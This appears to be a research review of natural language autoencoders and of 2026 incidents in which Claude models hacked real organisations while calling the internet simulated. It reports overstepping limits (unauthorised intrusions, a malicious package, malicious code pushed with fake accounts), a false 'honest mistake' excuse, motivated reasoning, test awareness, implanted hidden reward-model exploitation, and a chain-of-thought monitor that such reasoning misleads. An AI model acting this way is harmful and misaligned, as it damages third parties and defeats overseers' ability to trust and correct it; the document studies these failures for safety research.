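An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received an activation in place of a token. The researchers therefore first trained both parts on summaries of text. They had asked another Claude model to write each summary by imagining what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of the passage. During later training, a penalty kept the verbalizer's writing close to the style it had learned from these summaries.

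The reconstruction objective does not require the description to be true of the model, or even readable. In some early runs without the summaries, the text became garbled while the reconstructions improved. The summaries and the penalty keep the descriptions in English, but neither checks whether they are accurate.

### What the descriptions revealed about Claude

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the NLAs in five settings where they could predict what an activation should contain. Scores improved during training on all three models, though sometimes only slightly. On one classification test, the NLA for Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86%. They also checked whether the descriptions contained hidden codes by paraphrasing them, shuffling their order and translating them into French. The reconstructor still did nearly as well, so it was mostly using the descriptions' ordinary meaning.

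In the poem, the researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" throughout the description and changed related words to match. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and used the difference between the results to steer Claude at the line break. With strong enough steering, Claude stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and usually chose "mouse" or "house", but the intervention worked cleanly only about half the time.

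The audit of Opus 4.6 before its release examined early versions of the model that sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one Russian case, the descriptions suggested that the model had fixed on the idea that the user's first language was "really" Russian. The idea appeared before the prompt mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five transcripts covering five languages, the descriptions referred to the language the model would switch to long before it switched, and hardly ever to other foreign languages.

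The researchers guessed that in some training examples, someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. In those cases, guessing that the prompt came from a foreign speaker would have been right. As with the asthma rule, the model had learned a pattern that held in its training data but not elsewhere.

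In another case, the researchers rigged a tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that, and an attribution graph supported this. References to deception appeared only where Claude gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the discrepancy without planning to deceive.

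### Unstated awareness of being tested

Safety tests are less informative if a model behaves differently when it knows it is being tested. Researchers call this knowledge evaluation awareness. A model may mention in its chain of thought that it is being tested, but it may also represent this internally without writing about it.

One of Anthropic's tests checks whether Claude will blackmail an engineer called Kyle after learning that he is going to retire it and is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 declined to, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but the NLA's descriptions included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

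To measure this more widely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from Claude's responses in each transcript and had the NLA describe the activation at each one. They counted the transcript as aware if a judge model found awareness of a test in any of the 50 descriptions. Since they couldn't observe Claude's belief directly, they checked the measure by changing conditions that should make the belief more or less likely:

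- **Tests and real use.** The measure flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 tests. On seven of those ten, Claude never mentioned being tested. Among 50 transcripts of coding work inside Anthropic, it flagged two.
- **Steering.** The researchers found a direction that separated a prompt about undergoing testing from a matched control prompt. Steering towards testing raised the measure on all six tests they tried, and steering away lowered it.
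- **Realism.** They rewrote the prompts of 11 tests to look more like ordinary requests. The measure fell or stayed the same on every test, though some of the differences were small enough to be noise.

These results make it likely that the NLA was detecting something real, but a reading of 20% doesn't mean that Claude thought it was in a test 20% of the time. On the blackmail test, the measure was lower than the share of transcripts in which Claude openly mentioned a test, probably because one short remark in a long response can easily fall outside the 50 tokens measured.

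Asking Claude afterwards whether it had been in a test would take less work, but Claude could reread the whole conversation and draw a conclusion it hadn't reached at the time. It also might not answer honestly. The verbalizer receives only one activation, so it has less opportunity to work out the answer.

### Later measurements, and when the belief is false

By late 2026, Anthropic was asking whether evaluation awareness influenced what its models did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. Scores of 2 to 5 mean the evidence is weak or the awareness isn't connected to anything the model does. Scores of 6 or more mean the readouts connect the awareness to a concrete choice.

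Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, gives an earlier figure of about 29% for Claude Mythos Preview. That figure isn't comparable because it counts all transcripts in which the model privately considered that it might be in a test, whether or not this affected its behaviour.

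cheema argues that confusing wording and incomplete results leave it unclear how common the awareness is. Because Anthropic reported only the share of transcripts scoring 6 or more, for example, a reader can't tell how often Mythos 5.2 recognised a test without acting on it. Anthropic also gave little indication of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. The 43% might include cases where it made the model more careful and others where it made the model less careful.

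Behavioural tests provide some of the missing evidence. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempted it to cheat. Adding one line telling it that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut its cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The line cut Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). peralice calls the result tentative, and it comes from a single environment.

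A model can be wrong about whether it is being tested. The audit transcripts all came from tests, so Mythos 5.2 was right when it represented its situation as a test. If it represented real work as a test, it would be wrong, and peralice's result suggests that this mistake could change its behavior. The central question about the cybersecurity incidents of 2026 is whether Claude made this mistake.

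The 43% figure doesn't measure how often that happens. Measuring it would require applying the same method to real use, where false alarms are a problem. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the two coding transcripts that their measure had flagged, both were about designing tests, so the descriptions may have reflected that subject rather than a belief that the conversation itself was a test.

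### Identifying an activation without explaining it

In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Anthropic told the public that its new method "does speak for itself—literally". Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the training supports a much weaker claim. They imagine a description that makes two claims: that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it represents the model deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor to recover the activation. If so, replacing the second with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class might barely change the reward. A false explanation can therefore score as well as a true one if its wording leads the reconstructor to produce the same activation.

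They apply this to test awareness. Tests also differ from real use in things like artificial prompts and benchmark formatting. If an activation represented only "this prompt looks artificial", making the prompt more realistic would still lower the measure, even if the model held no belief about being tested. The steering result is a little harder to explain this way, because the direction came from a prompt that explicitly described testing, but the direction could still represent testing as a subject rather than a belief about being tested. The Russian case is ambiguous in the same way. The activations may have encoded a belief about the user or just a plan to answer in Russian, and the faulty training data could have produced either.

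Šekrst and Geld propose a check that uses the NLA's reconstructor. An investigator would edit the explanatory part of a description and reconstruct the activation from the original and edited versions. If the two reconstructions were the same, the reward would not support that part, and the investigator should mark it as unverified. If they differed, the investigator could steer the model with the difference and see whether its behaviour changed as the explanation predicted.

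In a similar earlier experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but included a formula in its instructions that rewarded even ones. Claude nearly always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the NLA's descriptions and steered with the difference. Claude then gave odd numbers more often than when they steered in a random direction. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so steering did more than promote a particular word.

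That is good evidence that the activation influenced Claude's choice. Šekrst and Geld point out that the activation could still have represented the instructions instead of a belief about the reward. The experiment is also fragile, since the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

### Invented detail

NLA descriptions often contain false claims about the text the model has just read. For a passage about Korean historical records, the description from the NLA for Opus 4.6 included a specific source that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more reliable than names and quotations. They also found that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred at neighbouring tokens. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training.

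On smaller open models, the problem grew with training. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) had one language model answer questions about a text using only the NLA's description. Another model split each description into separate claims and compared them with the text. The table shows their results for four NLAs that Anthropic released.

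| Model under study | Classification questions answered correctly | Claims that the text contradicts or doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 76.4% |

The descriptions are therefore informative even though most of their individual claims lack support. One source text gave the performer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description was right that the passage was about a real name, but it contained three different names, all wrong.

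Lek and colleagues trained new NLAs on three open models and found that both unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. The correlation between reconstruction quality and an index combining the two problems ranged from 0.78 to 0.96. This differs from the flat rate in the Claude NLAs, perhaps because the two studies used different models and judges.

A claim that the text doesn't support can still be true of the model. The first line of the couplet doesn't contain "rabbit", but a description that predicts the word is accurate about Claude's plan. If a model falsely believed that its user was Russian, an accurate description of that belief would also be unsupported by the text. If a proposed repair kept the verbalizer from ever departing from the text, the verbalizer would be useless for finding such beliefs.

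The repair that Lek and colleagues propose, Flow-NLA, changes what the reconstructor has to do. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), and that a description correctly calls it "horizontal". This rules out the last two possibilities, but the average of the remaining two is (0, 0), the same as the average of all four. For activations of length 1, the lowest possible expected error is

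2 − 2 · (length of the average activation)

This is 2 with or without the description, so the ordinary reward does not increase when the description is true and useful. Flow-NLA also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and has it remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1), the word "horizontal" now identifies (1, 0) as the right answer.

On Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models, Flow-NLA kept most of the gains in information while limiting the growth of invented detail. It also produced fewer writing defects than ordinary NLAs. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the new reward still favours whatever helps predict the activation, so it can encourage unsupported wording.

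*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called AVPO, which trains a model to write out the source text from an activation without seeing any question. The researchers generate eight attempts for each activation, score them on how well they preserve the gist, the details, and the names and numbers, and train the model to prefer the better attempts. A separate model then answers questions using only the reconstructed text, so a person can see whether a wrong answer came from a faulty reconstruction.

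AVPO outperformed the best earlier method by up to 17.1 percentage points on gist and 9.3 on detail. On clinical summaries, it invented patients' names much less often than tools trained to answer questions directly. These comparisons were with other kinds of verbalizer, not NLAs. Preference training also made the output more repetitive. In the version with the best gist score on Llama activations, the share of outputs in which at least half of the four-token sequences were repeats rose from 1.5% to 37%.

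AVPO's goal of reconstructing the text is the larger limitation for finding false beliefs. If a user writes that Sydney is Australia's capital, a perfect reconstruction would include that sentence whether or not the model accepted it. If the model supplied the error itself and the text never mentioned it, the training would discourage AVPO from reporting it.

### Good reconstructions from false claims

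Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested whether the reconstructor relies on the specific claims in a description. Dingeto took 1,517 claims from a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, changed each to a false alternative, and reconstructed the activation again. The original descriptions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect reconstruction. Changing a claim lowered the score by more than 0.05 in only about 2% of cases.

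That figure is a lower bound because the method isn't very sensitive. In a control test, it detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. But the score also held up under paraphrasing and fell sharply when Dingeto masked the content words, which suggests it depends mainly on the gist. Probes also recovered specific facts poorly, so the activation may not have contained many of the details the verbalizer supplied.

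Experiments on small models trained with artificial stories revealed a second way that false claims can succeed, which is for the verbalizer and reconstructor to develop a private code. For example, the verbalizer might always write "mirror" when the activation encodes a lamp, and the reconstructor might learn to treat "mirror" as meaning a lamp. The description would then be false, but the reconstruction would be excellent. Such codes appeared in all five runs with standard training. Giving the descriptions to a separately trained reconstructor exposed the codes, because it relied much less on the coded wording but still used the true claims.

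Dingeto's repair, RECAP, changes the model under study. It trains the model alongside small linear classifiers that learn to read chosen content from its activations, which encourages the model to keep that content readable. On the artificial stories, new verbalizers then described the chosen content correctly almost every time, and the codes disappeared.

The results were weaker on Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model. Verbalizers stated the chosen content correctly only 44% to 46% of the time, although without RECAP they almost never did. A new probe did better, ranking the verbalizer's true claims above its false ones with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without RECAP. When Dingeto edited descriptions to include lies while keeping the reconstruction score high, the probe still detected the lies with an AUROC of 0.95, while a probe without RECAP did no better than chance.

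This is the strongest of the proposed checks on specific claims, but it gives up the main advantage of an NLA, because developers have to choose the content in advance and train the model accordingly. The Pythia experiments also covered only which words appeared in a text. A probe that confirms a text mentioned Sydney can't show that the model believes anything about Sydney.

### Finding a false belief that nobody suspected

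The closest test of whether NLAs can do this used an implanted falsehood. Researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models, which score a model's answers during training, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit most of these preferences and hide that it was doing so.

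Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked an AI agent to find out why this model behaved oddly. The agent could succeed without the training data, using only conversation with the model and an NLA. Typically, it would ask for something like a recipe, see the model add chocolate, and find that the NLA described this as a known reward model bias. Some descriptions mentioned the Oxford study. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help the agent.

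So an NLA can reveal a specific false claim that an investigator didn't know to look for. But the descriptions presented the biases as known facts, just as they would have if the study had been real. The agent's job was to find the cause of the behaviour, not to judge whether the claim was true. The result also depended on the layer, since descriptions from NLAs trained on later layers didn't mention reward models. The verbalizer began as a copy of the audited model, so it may have drawn on its own memory of the documents as well as the activation.

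The Russian case is better evidence about natural errors, because nobody had planted the belief. But there, too, the researchers chose which transcripts to read because the model had behaved strangely. A model that holds a common misconception gives no such clue. Reading everything isn't practical, because an NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put the practical limit at about ten thousand tokens of a transcript.

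An automated reader could scan more descriptions and flag claims that conflict with an encyclopaedia, but invented details would cause many false alarms. If one description in 100 reports a false belief the model actually holds, and a tenth of the others contain an equally plausible false belief that was invented, the reader would flag about 11 descriptions in every 100, and only one would be worth pursuing.

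An NLA's claims are therefore best treated as suspicions that need two checks. An investigator first has to establish that the model really represents the claim. The claim should recur at neighbouring tokens and in rewordings of the prompt, and a probe trained without the NLA should also detect it. Editing the claim and steering the model with the difference should also change its answers to related questions. The investigator then needs evidence from outside the model that the claim is false.

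Nobody appears to have measured how often NLAs would pass such checks. In a fair trial, researchers would implant true and false claims in the same model using similar documents, then give the NLA's descriptions to investigators who hadn't been told what the claims were about. The researchers would count how many implanted beliefs the investigators found, how many false ones they recognised as false, and how many beliefs they reported that the model didn't hold.

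## The 2026 incidents in which Claude called the real internet a simulation

In 2026, Anthropic accidentally gave Claude models false information while testing how well they could carry out cyberattacks. In each exercise, a model had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's machines. Anthropic told the models in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In several runs, Claude broke into real organisations' systems, and its chain of thought often described them as simulated. The investigators knew the systems were real and had full transcripts and access to the models' activations, but they still couldn't establish what Claude had believed.

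In its first account, on 30 July, Anthropic blamed Claude's "false belief" about its targets and considered the three incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, took much of this back: "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed". The July account had relied on the chain of thought, so it had treated a belief that Claude stated as one it represented internally. The September assessment instead describes biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

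Each of the three original incidents involved a different model. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, and then got into a security company's database. An internal research model broke into another company's systems. Claude Opus 4.7 took and altered user data at a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and has examined it less closely.

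### The same evidence, alone and in context

To find out whether Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet, Anthropic showed each tool result from the original run to a separate copy of the model, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. In its chain of thought during the original run, Mythos 5 clearly treated new evidence as a sign of the real internet only three times, about 1% of actions. It described the results as part of the simulation for 72% of actions and didn't address the question for the other 27%.

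Mythos 5 could therefore recognise the evidence, but that doesn't show that it represented the internet as real during the run. The copies had to answer a question that the original could ignore, and they hadn't read a prompt that ruled out internet access. Security exercises often include realistic details, as Anthropic had pointed out in July, so a model that starts out confident it is in a simulation has good reason to discount a few realistic results.

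A model has much less reason to discount hundreds of realistic results than to discount one. Suppose a model initially gives the real internet a 1% chance, and each realistic result is four times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. After five independent results, the odds are 4⁵ to 99, or 1,024 to 99, a probability of about 91%. Mythos 5 avoided this conclusion by supposing that the simulation was very good. After finding a number of real domains, it wrote, "This is a very elaborate simulated-internet environment". If a model assumes that a simulation can reproduce anything, it won't treat any result as evidence that it is on the real internet.

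One of Mythos 5's reasons for calling the real internet a simulation may have been a sincere error. Early in the run, it wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then argued that it must be in a simulation, partly because the systems it reached gave the year as 2026, which was correct. The internal research model also suggested that it was in a "future-dated" replica. A model's training text ends before people start using the model, so it could easily be wrong about the date without any motive for the error. An investigator who saw that the conclusion relied on the date could have checked whether the date was right.

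Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of its answers. By action 250, the figure had fallen to about 15%, and it later stayed near zero for several hundred actions. The evidence doesn't explain the fall, because it still indicated that the internet was real. Mythos 5 may have come to represent the internet as simulated, or it may have become less willing to admit doubt. Unwillingness probably explains some of the fall, because the model acknowledged the possibility more often, 27% of the time instead of 13%, when the researchers described their question as a private note that operators wouldn't read.

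When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of cases it withdrew the admission and insisted that the environment was simulated. It stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it gave a 5% chance that its target was real, then called that figure a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2%. Anthropic concludes that at least one of two contradictory answers can't be an honest report. This may be too strong, because Smolin and Wilder found that models' stated probabilities can vary a lot between passages of reasoning about the same case. But Mythos 5 had received no new evidence between its two answers, and the change made it easier to continue.

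### Replaying the transcript with different evidence

All of these answers are stated beliefs. To find out what influenced the model's actions, Anthropic resampled edited transcripts:

1. Cut the original transcript shortly before an important action.
2. Edit the last turn or insert a new one, for example by adding signs that a system is real or simulated.
3. Run the model from that point many times. If a run lasts several turns, another Claude model makes up the results of its tool calls.
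4. Have a grading model count how often the original model still takes the action.

The method doesn't depend on the model's account of itself, but each run starts with everything the model did before the cut, so some of the later misbehaviour may be a continuation of what was already in the transcript.

When Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package, adding evidence that the internet was real made it much more likely to write that its target might be real. It did so in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%. It went ahead with actions outside the exercise in about 45% of runs with or without this evidence. In one run, it wrote that the package index looked real, or was a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

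Stating plainly that the host was on the public internet worked much better. No run then published the package by the original route, although in 22% the model looked for a simulated way to publish it. Mythos 5 may have been willing to act unless it was almost certain that its target was real. If its threshold was 95%, say, evidence that raised its confidence from 10% to 60% would change what it wrote but not what it did. It could then have reported its beliefs honestly and still have been reckless. Or it may have already settled on its plan and used the simulation to justify it. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. But Mythos 5 went ahead just as often when it wrote that its target might be real, which makes the attack weaker evidence that it firmly believed it was in a simulation.

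Another experiment suggests that the model's own recent activity affected whether it stopped. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of runs when the reminder was the last thing it read, in 55% when one turn of its own activity came after the reminder, and in 40% when three turns did.

### What the activations added

Anthropic used two tools to compare Claude's written reasoning with its activations. The natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in words, but sometimes invents details. The template lens (T-lens) measures how much an activation resembles the ones that usually come before a given word.

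To build a template for "probably", a researcher would collect the activations just before that word wherever it appears in a large body of text, and average them:

t_probably = average of the activations just before "probably"

The lens then compares a new activation with this average. Suppose activations had only two numbers, and the average was (3, 4) for "probably" and (4, −3) for "certainly". If the lens measured resemblance by the cosine of the angle between activations, a new activation of (4, 3) would score 24/25, or 0.96, for "probably" and 7/25, or 0.28, for "certainly". The activation would look like one that comes before a hedge, even if the model then wrote something else. The lens doesn't need labels for true and false, because it uses the words in the text as categories. But it gives only a score for each word, so it can suggest doubt without showing what the doubt is about.

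In sentences where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, the written text contained no hedging, but the T-lens showed raised scores for words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of token positions. The rate in a matched control was 8.2%, so most of the signal would also appear in the control text. The remaining difference might reflect doubt about the simulation, or doubt about whether the model's next step would work. Even real doubt about the simulation wouldn't make the claim a knowing falsehood, since a model can think something likely and still have doubts.

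Mythos 5 explicitly called the environment simulated in its reasoning for 234 actions. For 44 of them (19%), the NLA's descriptions included a signal that something was real. In one case, the model wrote that it was at a simulated checkout page, while the NLA's description was of a real one having loaded. Anthropic excluded cases in which the surrounding text used the word "real" or questioned the simulation, because the NLA might have picked up the signal from that text.

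"Real" is ambiguous here, though. A description of a "real" checkout page could mean that the page belonged to the actual payment company, or only that it worked and wasn't an error message. Running the NLA on exercises that really were sealed off from the internet would be a useful check. If it also described things as real in 19% of comparable cases there, the figure would not be evidence of unstated belief. Anthropic's assessment gives a control for the T-lens but not for this result.

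The researchers also applied the NLA to 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 had called its actions harmless and its environment simulated. They ran the NLA five times on each answer and counted a signal as stable if at least three runs found signs of rationalisation at ten or more tokens. This happened in 103 answers (4%). Some descriptions referred to the model "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that this may be harmless, because the model was writing an argument that its situation was simulated and would probably have carried on afterwards, so the NLA may simply have described the text.

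Anthropic judged these results inconclusive on their own but "weakly suggestive" that what Mythos 5 wrote didn't fully reflect its internal state. It found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest. Its researchers put more trust in the model's chain of thought and answers to questions, which they had more experience with, than in the interpretability results. They sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

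### The internal research model and Opus 4.7

The internal research model took the question of whether the internet was real more seriously. After its assigned target shut down, it spent about 50,000 tokens investigating the question and wrongly concluded that it had reached a complete replica. It then attacked systems it took to be other contestants' targets. Much later it recognised a real company's name and stopped.

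The model's reasoning was also biased. During the tests, it interpreted 31% of the pieces of evidence as signs that the system was real, while a separate copy that saw the same pieces one at a time did so for 66%. When Anthropic replayed the deliberation, the model reached the wrong conclusion 75% of the time. When the researchers suggested that it had been biased, it at least partly agreed in every answer and changed its conclusion to "real" in 28% of them.

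In this case, the NLA descriptions mostly showed no unstated belief that the environment was real. The exception came at one point after the model had established that its internet access was real, when the descriptions suggested that it was constructing reasons to continue. The researchers also found stable signs of rationalisation in 10 of 210 follow-up answers in which the model had said it wouldn't attack a real target but then carried on with its task. They found no reliable signal of this kind in answers where the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped. That comparison doesn't rule out the harmless reading, because an answer in which the model stops contains no argument for continuing.

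The model's conclusion about the internet also affected its behaviour. Researchers replayed the transcript from the point where the model had recognised the company, inserting a sentence at the start of its reasoning. The model backed off within ten turns in every run when the sentence stated that the environment was real, in 14% of runs when it was neutral, and in none when it stated that the environment was a simulation. This is the pattern we would expect if the model was acting on a belief about its environment. But with no inserted sentence, the model backed off in only 5.5% of replays, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

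Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was a real website with real users, but it was mistaken about having permission to attack it. When asked during the attack, it said the company was real 89% of the time and that it was authorised to access the system 75% of the time. When asked to divide its confidence between explanations, it gave an average of 47% to a real company that had made an arrangement with the organisers, 27% to a system built for the exercise and 25% to an unrelated company. When the researchers asked who had given permission and whether it covered a real company's working system, Opus 4.7 always conceded that it wasn't authorised, though such a pointed question may have prompted that answer.

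Claude's actions depended much more on evidence about permission than on evidence about whether the company was real. It acted against the website in about 69% of unedited replays and in about 67% when the researchers added a record showing that the business was years old. When they added a notice prohibiting access, the figure fell to about 23%, and most of the remaining actions were reading pages and data. A direct note from the operator reduced the figure to zero.

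| Model | False claim | Evidence that it was sincere | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal research model | The internet is a replica | It tested the claim, and its conclusion affected its actions | It favoured evidence for a replica, and rarely stopped in replays |
| Opus 4.7 | The organisers had permitted the attack | It mostly held back after reading that access was prohibited | It almost never questioned its permission, and withdrew the claim under questioning |
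| Mythos 5 | The internet is simulated | It stood down when told plainly that the host was real | It admitted more in private, and weaker evidence didn't change its actions |

The internal research model's case best fits a sincere error about the internet. Opus 4.7 may have been sincerely wrong about permission, but Anthropic reports no interpretability results for it. Mythos 5 fits least well, though nobody has shown that it was lying. None of the three cases meets the strict standard, which requires positive evidence that the model represented the false claim as true. The internal research model's activations showed no signs to the contrary, but nobody has measured how often the NLA would miss them.

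### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, found a similar problem in its own tests of Mythos 5 in July, for which the testers had deliberately allowed internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (23 October 2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst run, it tried to get malicious code into a real developer's software project and used fake accounts to press for approval, which the developer never gave. AISI acknowledged that its test design had enabled the behaviour "to some degree", The Record reported.

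XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic considered this incident about as serious as the earlier one involving Mythos 5, though the model departed somewhat less from its task because it tried permitted methods first. When an outsider pointed out the malicious code, Mythos 5 called it an "honest mistake" and tried to add it again. The model knew this excuse was false, whether or not it believed the developer was real. If a lie probe like those of Hollinsworth and colleagues flagged the excuse but not the claim that the developer was simulated, that would be some evidence that the claim was sincere. Neither organisation has reported such a test.

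AISI published its own investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), on the same day as Anthropic's. The researchers used compaction, in which a model on a long task replaces its earlier work with a summary to save space. They edited the summary that Mythos 5 would have read just before it submitted the code, adding up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the developer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue in a simulated environment or asked it about its situation.

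With about four additions, Mythos 5 stated more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet it continued the attack in all 25 runs even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Most of the other models showed a smaller gap between what they said and what they did. But when the researchers asked whether the developer was real, instead of whether the attack would harm a real person, they found a clear gap only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

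The gap doesn't necessarily mean that Mythos 5 was lying while it worked. A model can use knowledge for one task and not for another, as Slocum and colleagues found with their false law of gravity. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may have carried over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions.

They also listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the developer was real. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file in the project that contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human developers also use. In 34% it argued that the exercise had to be solvable, so the developer must be part of it. This assumes that attacking the developer was the intended solution. Only 12% mentioned the date, which had seemed important in Anthropic's incident.

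All the invalid arguments favoured the conclusion that the developer was simulated. That alone is weak evidence of a motive, because someone who is sincerely wrong will also mostly give bad arguments for the wrong answer. Stronger evidence is that Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, and that it called the developer simulated more often as the task went on. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that it probably engaged in "motivated reasoning". They didn't examine activations, and they acknowledge that both their main sources, the chain of thought and the answers to questions, come from the models under investigation.

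Compaction also makes it harder to decide whose belief is in question. The original summary described real people and systems with words such as "persona" and "sim", which the researchers replaced with neutral ones for their experiments. A model that reads such a summary sees its earlier conclusion stated as fact, without the evidence behind it. It could then be sincerely wrong because of reasoning that was biased hours earlier. But compaction doesn't always have this effect. In Anthropic's incident, Mythos 5's acknowledgement of possible harm fell to near zero after the first compaction but jumped to about 40% after the second.

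Anthropic and AISI offer different possible explanations for why newer models behave better. In 100 simulated scenarios, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Opus 5 and none for Opus 5.5. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have helped. AISI can't rule out that the newer models behaved well because they suspected a test of their alignment. Mythos 5 raised that suspicion in only 2% of runs, and newer Anthropic models did so much more often. This suspicion appears to have the opposite effect from believing that the targets are simulated, because it gives a model a reason to show restraint rather than to attack.

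METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, is reviewing both sets of incidents. It initially had eight weeks to review Anthropic's, with an option to extend. AISI is also sharing its transcripts. As of early December 2026, METR doesn't appear to have published findings on either set.

### Whether biased reasoning is a third category

Biased reasoning can accompany either sincere error or lying, because it concerns how a model reaches a conclusion, while sincerity depends on whether the model represents that conclusion as true. A biased model may come to represent a convenient falsehood as true, which makes it a sincere error. It may also continue to represent the claim as false, which makes it a knowing falsehood, or never settle whether the claim is true. *Truthful AI* warned that training could produce the sincere kind.

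To distinguish a biased sincere error from an innocent one, an investigator needs to know whether the model's goal influenced the belief, which a readout of the final belief can't show. Transcripts alone aren't enough either. When Anthropic replicated the incidents in simulated exercises, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. In 76% of those harmful runs, it seemed to treat the whole environment as simulated, and in the other 24% it called the systems real but took the people to be bots or actors. It never took such an action while writing that both were real. This pattern would appear whether the belief led to the harm or the model adopted the belief in order to proceed.

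The models may also have made this error without any motive. Anthropic suggests that, because many of its training environments are simulations, the models may have learned to assume they are in one whenever they are uncertain. This would be a sincere and systematic error, much like the asthma rule. But a general expectation of simulations can't explain everything, because the separate copies of Mythos 5 had the same training and judged most of the evidence to be real.

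A direct test would keep the evidence the same and change what the conclusion allows the model to do. Researchers could copy a transcript at the point where the model runs out of permitted options, offer one copy another way to finish the task, and use each copy's activations to check whether it represents the internet as real. A learned expectation should affect both copies equally, while motivated reasoning should make the copy without an alternative more likely to represent the internet as a simulation. Anthropic came close to this test when it gave the internal research model permission to abandon an impossible task without penalty. In every run, the model abandoned the task within four turns of finding that its target was gone. The researchers measured whether it quit, but not whether it represented the internet as real.

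Anthropic found that training affects the bias. It ran each model five times on 12 scenarios designed to provoke biased reasoning, and had a grading model score each run from 1 (best) to 10. Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1. A version trained from the same midpoint in training, with more exercises that reward accepting failure or respecting limits, averaged about 2.8. Most older models scored worse than Mythos 5, averaging about 4.5 to 5.9, so this measure of bias doesn't explain why Mythos 5 was the most harmful model in the replication.

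Biased reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's safeguards, a monitor built on Opus 4.8. The monitor reviews transcripts afterwards for sabotage and recklessness. It flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the chain of thought, but about 50% when the researchers removed the chain of thought and left only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results.
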